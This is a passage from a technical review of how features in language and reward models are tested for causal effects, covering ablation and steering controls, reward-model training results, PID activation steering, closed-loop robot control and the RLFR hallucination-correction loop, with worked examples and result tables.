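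Training is a slower route. Yang and colleagues used CausalRM and three other reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of solution pairs each reward model ranked correctly and the percentage of final answers the Qwen model got right after training with it. Before training, the Qwen model answered 66.9% correctly.

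| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Final answers correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 74.0 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 72.5 |
| Standard | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 48.0 |

InfoRM ranked pairs almost as well as the standard reward model, but training on it made the Qwen model much worse. During training, InfoRM's predicted rewards diverged sharply from the accuracy of the answers. The researchers ran these baselines themselves, and different settings might have helped InfoRM. Even so, reward models with similar ranking accuracy can produce different results when used for training.

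This matters for SARM and SteerRM because both were evaluated only on reward scores and rankings. Neither study used its edited reward model to select newly generated answers or train on them, so they leave untested whether the edits lead to safer or more accurate text. A simple test would be to generate several answers to each prompt, choose one with the original reward model and one with the edited version, and have independent judges compare the two.

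## Testing whether a feature causes the behaviour

A feature that helps choose good drafts may be useless for producing them, depending on which of three claims about it are true. *Prediction* means outputs with a higher feature score are more likely to have the true outcome. *Control* means changing the feature changes the output. *Improvement* means this change makes the true outcome more likely. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a feature can predict the true outcome without controlling the output, or control the output without making the true outcome more likely.

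### Observing and intervening

Let $F$ be 1 when a feature is high and 0 when it is low, and let $Y$ be 1 when the answer is correct. $P(Y=1 \mid F=1)$ is the share of correct answers among those where the feature happens to be high. $P(Y=1 \mid do(F=1))$ is the share of correct answers when somebody forces the feature to be high in every answer. Judea Pearl introduced the $do$ notation for interventions.

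These two probabilities can differ when a common cause affects both $F$ and $Y$. Suppose the common cause $U$ is whether a solution is complete, as in the study by Nagilla and colleagues. Half of all solutions are complete, and $F$ matches $U$ 90% of the time. A complete solution is correct with probability 0.8 and an incomplete one with probability 0.2. The feature itself has no effect on the answer. Of the solutions with a high feature, 90% are complete, so

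$$P(Y=1 \mid F=1) = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

When the feature is low, only 26% of solutions are correct, so the feature predicts correctness well. But forcing it up does not complete any solutions. Half of them are still incomplete, and

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(F=1)) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.50$$

which is the accuracy without any edit. If $U$ is the only common cause, the general formulas are

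$$P(Y \mid F=f) = \sum_u P(Y \mid f, u)\,P(u \mid f), \qquad P(Y \mid do(F=f)) = \sum_u P(Y \mid f, u)\,P(u)$$

Observing a high feature value changes the probability that the solution is complete, but setting the feature does not. In many sciences, researchers have to measure the common causes and apply the second formula. With a language model, they can run the same prompts with and without the edit, so they don't need to know what $U$ is.

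The feature in this example is still a good reward for best-of-n. If completeness varies independently between drafts, choosing a draft in which the feature is high, whenever there is one, raises accuracy from 50% to 62% with two drafts and 71% with four. Accuracy approaches 74% as more drafts are added. Selection works even though the edit doesn't, because it picks drafts that are already complete.

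Selection needs only prediction, while editing the generating model needs control and improvement. Editing does not strictly need prediction, because pushing along a direction could help even if the direction's natural activity predicts little about the answer. Anyone editing a reward model needs to know that the edit changes which answers the model prefers, and that the new preferences agree better with the true outcome.

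### Removing, amplifying and comparing

Ablation means removing a feature, usually by setting it to zero or its average value, and measuring what gets worse. A drop in performance suggests that the feature was necessary under the conditions tested. Amplification means increasing the feature's activation in a model that lacks the behaviour. If the behaviour appears, the feature was sufficient to produce it in that model.

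These tests can disagree. If either of two features is enough to produce a behaviour, removing just one changes nothing. If the behaviour needs both features, amplifying just one changes nothing. A negative result from either test alone is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no causal role.

A positive result needs a control, because almost any large edit changes the output. Researchers usually compare the edit with one that uses a random feature or direction. The control should be active about as often as the feature of interest and move the activations about as far. Otherwise, the comparison may only measure the size of the edit.

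Steering in both directions also helps to rule out general damage to the model. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, fitted probes to activations at the end of one event in a story to predict what kind of event would come next. They then steered two models along the probe direction for events that change relationships between characters. In OLMo, an open model with 32 billion parameters, a push of 16 times the normal spread along this direction raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and an equal push the other way lowered it by 24 points. A random direction also lowered the share, so general disturbance could explain part of the decrease, but it would not explain the increase.

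Gemma was harder to control than OLMo, even though its probes predicted the next event better, with a mean average precision (a measure of ranking quality) of 0.754 compared with 0.701. At higher strengths, steering Gemma in either direction reduced the share of relationship events and often ruined the text. Jung and colleagues chose OLMo for their main experiment after it responded well in a pilot, so its result may not be typical. They also acknowledge that successful steering does not show that OLMo uses this direction when it isn't being steered.

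Another check is specificity, or whether the edit changes only the intended property. In OLMo, the push also changed how often events altered a character's thoughts or the outside world. Another example comes from *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models. Its author derived directions for six concepts from contrasting pairs of texts and added them to the activations of a Skywork reward model. All six raised the reward, even though two of the concepts, confidence and hedging, are roughly opposites. The confidence direction raised it by 0.77 per unit and the hedging direction by 0.71. The directions probably share some other property that the model rewards, so their names don't reliably describe what the edits do.

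A feature's effect should also persist when the prompt's wording or layout changes but its meaning stays the same. If amplifying the feature favours the correct answer with the options in one order and a wrong answer with them in another, the feature may be acting on the options' letters or positions rather than their content.

### Features that predict wrong answers

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, applied most of these tests to SAE features. They converted eight datasets, covering subjects such as common sense, medicine and fact-checking, to multiple-choice questions for Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. They presented the questions with three prompt templates and four orders of answers. Their main measure was the margin

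$$m = z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $z_{\text{correct}}$ is the model's raw score for the correct letter and $z_{\text{wrong}}$ is its highest raw score for any wrong letter. The model answers correctly when $m$ is positive.

The features predicted errors fairly well. Simple classifiers using up to 1,000 features at the last token of the prompt separated wrong from correct answers with an average AUC of 0.715, and confident errors from confident correct answers with an average of 0.739.

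Before editing anything, the researchers screened the features for artefacts. They measured how strongly each feature depended on the letter of the correct answer, the prompt template, the order of the answers and surface properties of the text. They rejected any feature above the 80th percentile of the tested features on any of these measures. They also required consistent evidence from several datasets and checked how each decoder direction aligned with the answer letters. This left 55 features for the main test.

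For each feature, they took the test questions on which it was most active, up to ten. They set the feature to zero, set it to its average or amplified it at three strengths, and compared the results with those of the same edits to random active features. They also tested features from an adapted version of HalluSAE, an earlier method for detecting hallucinations, but did not screen these for artefacts.

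| Edited tokens | Features | Edits | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong | Average size of margin change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Selected | 21,110 | 16 | 17 | 0.158 |
| Question | Random | 15,150 | 1 | 9 | 0.135 |
| Answer options | Selected | 20,170 | 19 | 19 | 0.216 |
| Answer options | Random | 13,395 | 7 | 4 | 0.159 |
| Last prompt token | Selected | 2,500 | 2 | 9 | 0.154 |
| Last prompt token | Random | 9,950 | 18 | 22 | 0.237 |
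| Last prompt token | HalluSAE | 3,650 | 5 | 9 | 1.760 |

There is some evidence that the selected features control the model's answers. When the edits covered both the question and the answer options, the selected features moved the margin by 0.187, compared with 0.146 for random features. They also corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058%. But the researchers did not match the random features for how often they were active or how large the edits were. After the researchers adjusted for edit size, the selected features had a clear advantage in margin change only for edits to the answer options. At the last prompt token, random features had the larger effect.

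Editing the selected features on the question or the answer options gave little evidence of improvement, since it corrected 35 wrong answers and made 36 correct ones wrong. These totals combine removing features with amplifying them, which should have opposite effects, so the near-even split doesn't by itself show that the effects have no consistent direction. Changing the template or reordering the answers was a more informative test. The researchers did not detect that the effects of selected features were any more consistent in direction under these changes than those of random features.

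The rarity of changed answers is only limited evidence against a causal effect, because the models were usually confident when they were wrong. The larger model answered 41.4% of questions incorrectly, and on 39.3% of all questions it gave a wrong letter a probability of at least 70%. About 95% of its errors were therefore confident, and a small edit to a single feature is unlikely to reverse a confident error. Editing several features together might change more answers, but Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested only one at a time.

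Strong control does not guarantee improvement. On average, the HalluSAE features moved the margin about 11 times as far as the selected features did at the same token, but they did not correct detectably more answers. Of the 711 features that the HalluSAE classifiers used, 679 (95.5%) failed the artefact screen in every setting where a classifier had selected them. This high rate should be compared with the 59% of features that would exceed the 80th percentile on at least one of the four percentiles by chance, if the percentiles were independent. The groups also differ in how often their features are active, as well as in their susceptibility to artefacts. The typical HalluSAE feature was active on 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for the typical selected feature.

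The HalluSAE classifiers predicted errors with an AUC of 0.775, but classifiers built on random sets of active features reached 0.761. Information about errors seems to be spread over many features, so a feature's usefulness in such a classifier is weak evidence that it has a special role in producing the error.

### Better answers or better formatting

An edit can also raise a benchmark score without making the model much more accurate. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model before, during and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Training rewarded only correct answers inside a box or a pair of answer tags. The researchers trained one SAE on activations from all these stages, so that each feature kept the same direction across them. Reinforcement learning most strengthened the features that responded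 to arithmetic operators, mathematical delimiters and the start of a new paragraph or step.

To test whether these features caused the gain, Du and colleagues added the features' decoder directions to the original model's activations. They scored the answers in three ways, with results shown in per cent.

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Uses the required format |
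|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Original, steered at strength 10 | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| Original, steered at strength 20 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

At strength 10, steering almost quadrupled the score that required both a correct answer and the right format. But accuracy regardless of format rose by only 5.8 points, with widely overlapping confidence intervals, so this increase may be due to chance. Random directions did not produce the same peak. The experiment is good evidence that the features control formatting. Better formatting is an improvement if a program has to extract the answers, but a person who can read an answer in any format gains little.

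According to the paper's summary, steering recovers around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning. In this test, steering recovered more than the full gain on the strict measure, but most of that gain came from formatting, so the 80% should not be read as the share of mathematical ability that steering can supply.

Du and colleagues also looked for features involved in the arithmetic itself. They chose a small set that was active in the original model's rare correct solutions, distinguished hard problems from trivial ones, grew stronger on several mathematical benchmarks and was prominent late in the solutions. When they removed this set from the trained model, its accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, fell from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point, and removing random sets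 of the same size had almost no effect. Scores on tests of logic and general knowledge also hardly changed. In one example, the model without the arithmetic features still wrote orderly steps but got the numbers wrong.

These controls are good evidence that the trained model needs the features for arithmetic. Amplifying the features was much less successful, since holding them at a target value in the original model raised accuracy by 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues observed that the features stay active as the trained model writes but fade in the original model. They infer that the features belong to a computation that the model must sustain, and that holding them at a constant value cannot replace it. Alternatively, the original model may lack other features the computation needs.

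The size of the effect is uncertain. For GSM8K, comparisons in the same table show drops of about 12, 30 and 34 to 37 points, with no explanation for the large differences. Tests on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were inconclusive.

### Edits that create unfamiliar activations

Even a repeatable effect with good controls may not show how the unedited model works. An edit can create an activation the model would never produce by itself, and later layers may respond to it through mechanisms the model doesn't normally use.

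A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 when a claim is supported and −1 when it is not, but no later layer uses this coordinate. Suppose the second coordinate is normally 0, but the later layers would write more cautiously if it rose. A researcher chooses the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. For an unsupported claim, the activation is $(-1, 0)$ and its reading along $v$ is −0.71. For a supported claim, the reading is 0.71, so $v$ predicts support perfectly. To give the unsupported claim the reading of a supported one, the researcher adds $\sqrt{2}\,v$:

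$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second coordinate is now 1, and the model writes more cautiously. The edit caused this through a pathway that is normally inactive. The model's information about support is normally in the first coordinate, which affects nothing, so the result wrongly suggests that the model uses this information to control how cautiously it writes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this kind of interpretability illusion in 2023.

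The illusion matters for explanations. It also matters if the same direction serves as both a reward and a steering vector, because the part of the direction that predicts support is separate from the part that changes the text. It may not matter to someone who only wants more cautious text, since the edit does control the output.

One partial safeguard is to measure how unusual the edited activation is. *reward-lens* includes such a check, based on *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper by Grant and colleagues. It computes the Mahalanobis distance

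$$D(x') = \sqrt{(x' - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x' - \mu)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of ordinary activations. With a single coordinate, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the second coordinate in the example normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.01, the edit moves it by 100 standard deviations. The library classifies an unusual activation with little effect on the reward as harmless and one with a large effect as potentially misleading.

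A small distance does not guarantee that an activation is natural. The first coordinate in the example is always −1 or 1, so its mean is 0 if both values are equally common. The edit sets the coordinate to 0, which has a distance of zero even though the model never produces that value. Ablating a feature by setting it to its average can have the same problem.

### Value neurons and massive activations

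The largest effect in this literature comes from an ablation with this kind of uncertainty. Xu and colleagues identified value neurons, the coordinates their probe relied on most to predict whether a solution would succeed. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, they set the top 1% of these neurons to zero, one layer at a time, and measured accuracy on MATH500. The unedited model scored 75.2%.

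| Layer | Value neurons | Random coordinates | Coordinates for predicting the next token | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 73.4 |
| **Average** | **20.3** | **74.6** | **76.4** | **65.8** |

For the next-token control, the researchers trained a probe of the same design to predict the next token and removed the coordinates it relied on most. Wanda is a method for finding important parts of a network from the sizes of its weights and activations.

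The table shows that the model almost certainly needs the removed coordinates to solve these problems. It is much less certain that the model needs them because they represent value, since damaging a coordinate that the whole model depends on would also ruin mathematical reasoning.

To test this, Xu and colleagues compared accuracy on different tasks after removing the value neurons in layer 2. Accuracy fell by 40.2 points on GSM8K and by 16 points on ARC, a set of science questions. It rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 on another. This rules out a complete breakdown, at least for layer 2. But the ablation harmed mathematics least in layer 2, and the researchers report no such comparison for layer 5, where accuracy fell to almost zero. Factual questions also need only short answers, so errors have less opportunity to accumulate than in a long derivation.

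Xu and colleagues warn that the selected coordinates might overlap with ones that have very large activations, and that a probe trained on different solutions might select different coordinates. The overlap is plausible because they rank coordinates by their weights in the probe, and in ordinary gradient descent, inputs with large values produce large updates to their weights.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, give a reason to take this warning seriously. In many language models, a few coordinates of the activations reach enormous values at certain tokens. These massive activations help create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention largely regardless of their content. In the middle layers of the ten models studied, a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the activations, mainly because of the massive ones.

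The researchers trained several SAEs on the same activations with different random starting points. They ranked the features by how much removing each one increased the model's prediction error, then checked whether another run had a feature with a similar decoder direction. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random, so the features that seemed most important were less reproducible.

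They explain this by showing that an SAE can build the dominant direction from several features whose other components cancel. Suppose the dominant direction is $(1, 0)$, and the SAE represents the activation with two features, each with an activity of 100:

$$100\,(0.8, 0.6) + 100\,(0.8, -0.6) = (160, 0)$$

Removing the first feature leaves $(80, -60)$. The second coordinate was 0 in the original activation, so the ablation creates a large disturbance there, even if neither feature has a useful meaning. Another SAE could represent the same activation with different pairs of features.

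Further tests support this explanation. In four models, removing only the part of a feature outside the dominant direction did 88 to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. When Delisle and Tan trained the SAEs without the dominant direction and added it back afterwards, 73 to 99.5% of the top 50 features in the affected models had a match in another run.

Qwen-2.5-7B, the base of the model Xu and colleagues tested, was among the worst affected. One direction accounted for 99.9% of the variance in its middle layer, and on average only 6% of the 50 most damaging features had a match. Delisle and Tan's work makes the large-activation explanation credible but does not test it, because they studied SAE features in a middle layer, whereas value neurons are single coordinates in early layers.

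The random control can't settle the question because, if a layer has five massive coordinates, a random 1% of coordinates misses all five about 95% of the time. Selecting coordinates with Wanda, which takes activation size into account, caused more damage than random selection, especially in layer 3, but much less than removing the value neurons. A better control would remove other coordinates with equally large activations. Another would set the value neurons to their average instead of zero, which would preserve any large constant activation that later layers rely on while removing the variation that could carry information about value. If accuracy still collapsed, the case for value neurons would be much stronger.

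### Contribution and causal importance in reward models

The linear readout $u$ of an ordinary reward model weights whole parts of the network as well as SAE features. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and the model adds their outputs together. *Attribution* assigns each block $j$ its direct contribution to the reward, $u \cdot h_j$, where $h_j$ is the block's output at the last token.

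*reward-lens* compared attribution with patching, an intervention that replaces a block's activations with those from another text. The paper tested two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, each with 64 blocks. It ran each model on a preferred answer, replaced the activations of one block at a time with those from the rejected answer, and measured how much the reward changed. If attribution were a good guide to causal importance, the blocks with the largest contributions would also have the largest patching effects.

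Components with larger direct contributions to the reward did not generally have larger patching effects. The rank correlation between the sizes of the two averaged −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM. In one Skywork example, the last feed-forward block had the largest contribution, 5.60 reward units, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first feed-forward block changed the reward by 30.31 units, although its direct contribution was unremarkable.

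Each of these averages covers only three pairs of answers, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, and the individual correlations range from −0.445 to 0.125. The averages justify distrust of attribution, but they do not establish that large contributors tend to be causally unimportant. The test also covered whole blocks, so the correlation for SAE features may be different.

The explanation in the paper is that the network is redundant, so parallel paths compensate when a late block changes. This is less convincing for the last feed-forward block, because no later layer can compensate for it. The block may contribute about the same amount to both answers, so that swapping its activations changes little. The large effect of patching the first block may arise because every later layer works with its output. Patching it makes the rest of the network process a mixture of two texts,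 which can change the reward drastically even if the first block has nothing to do with judging quality.

Attribution took about 10 seconds for a pair of answers, whereas patching all 64 blocks took about half an hour. Patching only the blocks with the largest contributions would be faster. But if the true correlation is close to zero, this selection will be little better than a random one, and it will miss blocks that affect the reward through later layers.

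## Feedback loops between reading a feature and changing it

Most of the steering experiments so far push a feature with a strength set beforehand. This is an open loop, because nothing that happens during the run changes the push. In a closed loop, a program measures the model as it runs and uses the results to choose the next correction. The correction can then suit the particular text, but the measurement becomes hard to interpret if the program also edits what it measures.

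### The parts of a loop

In control engineering, the *target* is the value a measured quantity should have, and the *sensor* is whatever measures it. The *error* is the target minus the reading. The *actuator* is whatever changes the system in response to the error, such as a program that adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations. The *delay* is the time between an error and its correction showing up in the reading.

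Suppose two drafts have readings of 0.2 and 0.7 along a direction for factual support, and the target is 0.8. A fixed push of 0.6 takes the first draft to the target but the second to 1.3. A *proportional controller* instead makes the push a multiple $K$ of the error, where $K$ is the loop gain. If $y_0$ is the starting reading and $\tau$ the target, the reading $y$ settles where

$$y = y_0 + K(\tau - y), \qquad \text{so} \qquad y = \frac{y_0 + K\tau}{1 + K}$$

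With a gain of 3, the first draft settles at $(0.2 + 2.4)/4 = 0.65$ and the second at 0.775, both fairly close to the target but below it. The first draft needs a constant push of 0.45 to stay at 0.65, and the controller produces that push only because an error of 0.15 remains. If the error were zero, the push would be zero too, and the reading would fall back to 0.2.

A higher gain leaves a smaller error, but delay makes the loop unstable. If the controller computes each push from the previous reading, a gain of 3 gives readings of 0.2, 2.0 and −3.4, each three times as far from 0.65 as the one before. The reading settles at 0.65 only if the controller responds almost instantly or changes its push gradually.

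An *integral term* removes the remaining error by adding up past errors. If the push is half of this running sum, the first draft's reading goes from 0.2 to 0.5, 0.65 and 0.725, and continues towards 0.8. At the target the error is zero, but the sum still supplies the necessary push of 0.6. However, the sum keeps growing while the reading is too low, which can carry the reading past the target. A *derivative term* counteracts this by reducing the push when the error is shrinking quickly. A PID controller combines all three terms.

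A program that clamps a feature also computes the push from an error, but it applies the push once and doesn't measure the result. In the earlier worked example, clamping to 5 produced a reading of 5.3, and the program didn't correct the difference.

### PID Steering and its loop over layers

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, use the three terms to compute steering vectors. They start from two sets of prompts, one with the wanted property and one without it. At each layer $k$, the error $r(k)$ is the mean activation over the first set minus the mean over the second. Several common steering methods add a multiple of $r(k)$ to the activations, which the researchers interpret as proportional control. PID Steering also keeps $S(k)$, the sum of the errors at all earlier layers, and computes the steering vector $u(k)$ from three terms:

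$$u(k) = K_p\, r(k) + K_i\, S(k) + K_d\,\big(r(k) - r(k-1)\big)$$

The index $k$ counts layers, not tokens. In the sequential version of the method, the researchers add the vector at one layer, run the training prompts through the next layer and measure the difference that remains. The feedback therefore happens while they construct the vectors. When a user later sends a prompt, the program applies the finished vectors without measuring anything in the new text, so this is an open loop. A non-sequential version computes every difference from unedited activations, so it has no feedback even during construction.

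The theory approximates each layer by a linear map:

$$r(k+1) \approx A(k)\,\big(r(k) - u(k)\big) + w(k)$$

Here $A(k)$ is the average effect of a small change at layer $k$ on the next layer. The disturbance $w(k)$ arises because a layer responds differently to different prompts. With proportional control alone and $K_p = 1$, each push cancels the existing error, but every layer adds a new error $w(k)$. Nguyen and colleagues prove that an integral term can cancel the part of a steady disturbance that a push can reach through $A(k)$. They also prove that, under their assumptions, adding a derivative term does not increase the first overshoot.

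The expected pattern appears in a randomly initialised network with 150 layers and in a pretrained Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. But a controller needs time to settle, and Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the main tests, has only 32 layers, each of which computes something different. The theory motivates the method well but guarantees little about a particular model.

The researchers tested whether the vectors made models write less toxic text. The table shows the percentage of toxic outputs according to a trained classifier and according to Llama-3-8B-Instruct acting as a judge.

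| Steering | Gemma-2-2B, classifier | Gemma-2-2B, judge | Llama-3-8B, classifier | Llama-3-8B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.17 | 13.42 | 5.80 | 15.00 |
| Proportional, non-sequential | 1.12 | 5.20 | 1.78 | 6.56 |
| Proportional, sequential | 0.68 | 3.23 | 1.21 | 5.09 |
| PID, sequential | 0.51 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 4.36 |

Proportional steering without feedback produces most of the reduction. Measuring the remaining difference after each edit helps further, and the integral and derivative terms add a little more. In all four columns, PID Steering's lead over sequential proportional steering is no larger than the variation reported for its own score over ten runs. The lead is clearer with a second judge model, at 3.40% against 3.70% on Gemma and 4.90% against 5.73% on Llama. PID Steering also has two extra gains to tune, which gives it an advantage when methods are compared at their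 best settings.

Other methods do run their loops over generated text. RE-Control, introduced in the section on steering, reads the hidden state at every token and adjusts it to raise a predicted reward. Nguyen and colleagues describe Linear Semantic Control, a 2024 method by Cheng and Amo Alonso, as moving activations at each token into a region considered safe. Both methods respond to the current text, but they take their measurements inside the model they edit.

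### A sensor in the world

Robots offer a way around this because a program can measure what they do. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) steer OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. They selected ten neurons associated with words for motion, such as "up" and "forward". Earlier work had set such neurons to a constant value. In one example, a constant value made the arm lift a mug so high that it hit the top of the microwave it was supposed to go into.

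The new controller sets the neurons' activity at each time step $t$ from the error $e^t$ between a target and the arm's measured height or speed:

$$\alpha^t = 4\,e^t + 0.5 \sum_{j=0}^{t} e^j + 1\,(e^t - e^{t-1})$$

The height target is twice the starting height, and the speed target is 30 cm/s. The program keeps $\alpha^t$ between 0 and 20 because stronger settings had disrupted the tasks. The researchers trained a second controller for each task by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for both steering and completing the task.

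They tested both on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. The table shows averages over its four groups of tasks.

| Control | Height (m) | Success when steering height (%) | Speed (cm/s) | Success when steering speed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 71.4 | 14.2 | 71.4 |
| Constant 20 | 0.76 | 27.4 | 12.3 | 1.9 |
| PID | 0.79 | 71.0 | 14.3 | 72.5 |
| Learned | 0.79 | 73.9 | 14.2 | 76.1 |

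Babu and colleagues conclude that feedback preserves task success while still steering effectively. The success rates support the claim about task success, but average height and speed barely changed, and a controller that does almost nothing would also preserve task success. The speed controller may have been too weak. If it measured speed in metres per second, an arm moving at 15 cm/s would have an error of 0.15, and the proportional term and 20 steps of accumulated error would give a strength of about 2. Even a constant strength of 5, the weakest in the study, had little effect on speed. If the controller had used centimetres per second, the same error would have immediately pushed the strength to its limit of 20, and the tasks would probably have failed.

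The controllers did better on pick-and-place tasks from BridgeData V2, another robotics dataset. For height, the researchers measured how far and how long the arm stayed above a threshold. PID control raised this measure from 39.2 to 47.3, almost as much as the constant setting did. It also raised the success rate from 40% to 46%, whereas the constant setting reduced it to 12.5%. PID control raised average speed from 16.9 to 18.9 cm/s, and the learned controller raised it to 21.4 cm/s. Neither controller reduced the success rate, but both speeds were far below the target of 30 cm/s.

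The PID controller has an external sensor, so changing a neuron can alter the measured height only by moving the arm. The learned controller instead takes as inputs the activity of the ten neurons, the latest change in that activity, its own previous output and the elapsed time. Height and speed affect it only through the reward during training, so it does not measure them directly at run time.

### The loop in RLFR

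Prasad and colleagues call their system RLFR, for reinforcement learning from feature rewards. When it answers a question, the program follows these steps:

1. The model writes an answer, and the localisation and classification probes scan its claims in order.
2. The program stops at the first claim to which the classification probe gives at least a 0.7 probability of being unsupported.
3. In a separate context, the program presents the text as a student's work, says that a grader has flagged the claim, and asks the model to maintain, correct or retract it. The model writes up to 32 responses, and the program chooses one by majority vote and probe score.
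4. If the chosen response is a correction or retraction, the program inserts it after the claim, and the model continues writing from there.
5. Scanning resumes after the insertion. The process ends when no further claim reaches the threshold, the answer reaches its maximum length or the program has intervened 30 times.

The finished answer still contains the false claim, followed by something like "actually, let me check that" and the correction. The controller either intervenes or does nothing. It intervenes by inserting text and never edits activations directly. The probes skip the inserted text, and no later step checks whether the repair succeeded, so the loop responds to new claims but not to its own failed repairs.

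The 58% fall in hallucinations has three parts, which follow from the average number of unsupported claims per answer.

| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, no insertions | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model, with insertions | 9.6 | 35 |
| After accounting for repairs and false alarms | 7.4 | 13 |

Only the first 10 points come from the trained model writing fewer unsupported claims on its own. The largest part, 35 points, comes from having corrections in the context while the model writes the rest of the answer. The last 13 points come from counting the repairs themselves. The system corrects or retracts about 3.1 unsupported claims per answer but wrongly disputes 0.9 true ones.

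After training, the recheck no longer filters out the probe's mistakes. Before training, when the model wrote one response per claim, it defended 29 to 43% of the true claims that the probe had wrongly flagged. After training, it defended almost none. Training rewarded good corrections and retractions, so the model had little incentive to defend a claim. The damage is limited because most flagged claims are in fact unsupported.

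It is less clear why the inserted text helps so much. One correction can prevent later errors that would have built on the first, and repeated corrections may also make the model more careful in general. Prasad and colleagues report that insertions reduced later hallucinations by about 25 points even with the original, untrained model, which repaired only about 21% of the unsupported claims the probe caught. Accurate corrections therefore can't be the whole explanation, and a general increase in caution seems likely. The number of claims per answer fell only from 63.6 to 59.1, so the model did not simply stop making claims.

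Comparing insertions with no insertions therefore doesn't show how much the feedback contributed. A useful control would insert the same number of corrections after randomly chosen claims, or add a sentence of doubt at regular intervals. If hallucinations fell as much, most of the 35 points would come from the inserted text rather than from where the probe placed it.

Gemini labelled the probes' training data and then produced all of these counts with the same prompts and tools, so any systematic error it makes affects both.

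Sometimes the loop made the text worse. In an earlier version, the probe occasionally fired again immediately after an insertion, which produced one correction after another until the answer became incoherent. The researchers stopped this by adding line breaks after each insertion. A different failure remained in about 3% of answers. In one, the model corrected a detail of a United States court case but later wrote that it had never heard of the case. From then on, it alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. Prasad and colleagues attribute such failures to insertions that put the model in contexts it had not been trained to handle.

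### When the sensor measures the correction

If the program edits activations directly, successfully controlling a feature can make its reading useless as evidence about the text. The two drafts in the earlier example originally had readings of 0.2 and 0.7, which suggested that the second was better supported. A controller with an integral term could bring both readings to 0.8 without improving the text of either draft. As the controller holds readings closer to the target, they depend less on the text.

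The sizes of the pushes still give some information, since the first draft needed a push of 0.6 and the second only 0.1. For the first edited token, subtracting the push recovers the original reading exactly. For later tokens, subtracting the current push is not enough, because the model computes their activations from earlier edited activations and from text that those edits influenced.

Moving the sensor to another layer or using a second probe helps only partly. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so much of a push can carry over to later layers. If the second probe's direction $v_2$ has a dot product of 0.5 with the edited direction $v$, a push of 0.6 along $v$ raises the second probe's reading at that layer by 0.3, even if the text doesn't change.

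A sensor is independent if an edit can change its reading only by changing the behaviour itself. The measured height of a robot arm meets this condition. For text, one option is to have an unedited copy of the model read the finished draft and apply the probe to the copy's activations. The edit can then affect the reading only through the text, but the probe may still give a high score to an invented claim that sounds well supported. Comparing the claim with reliable sources is a stronger check because the result depends on facts outside the model. Such checks are slow and expensive, so a practical compromise would be to use the probe on every claim and check a random sample externally to see whether the score still tracks accuracy.

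RLFR avoids the direct form of this problem because it inserts text instead of editing activations. But the model computes later activations from a context that includes the insertions, so a lower hallucination score on a later claim could mean that the claim is better supported, or only that the surrounding text has become more cautious. The monitor caught 56% of unsupported claims with insertions, compared with 61% without them, and its precision was 85% instead of 88%. These drops are small, so the monitor remained useful. They are consistent with slight interference from the insertions, but the remaining claims may also have been harder to classify.

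### "Closed-loop control" as an aim

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's essay on its research programme, describes model training as usually closer to an open loop. Developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the set-up and train again. The essay proposes "closed-loop control" instead, with the aim of observing what a model is learning from each example and intervening while it learns. Prasad and colleagues present RLFR as the first concrete demonstration of this vision.

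RLFR's training is a closed loop in that scores for the model's current outputs determine its next update, as in reinforcement learning generally. Scoring with probes takes much less compute, but the probes score what the model writes and don't measure what it learns from each example. The essay describes the hallucination work as a very early example of what the approach can achieve.

The most conventional controller in RLFR's training does not use an internal feature as its sensor. The researchers wanted 40% of the model's repairs to be retractions. At each step, the program measured the actual share $\hat r$, using Gemma's written judgements to check what each repair did, and updated a penalty on the reward for retractions:

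$$\lambda_{n+1} = \lambda_n + 0.2\,(\hat r - 0.4)$$

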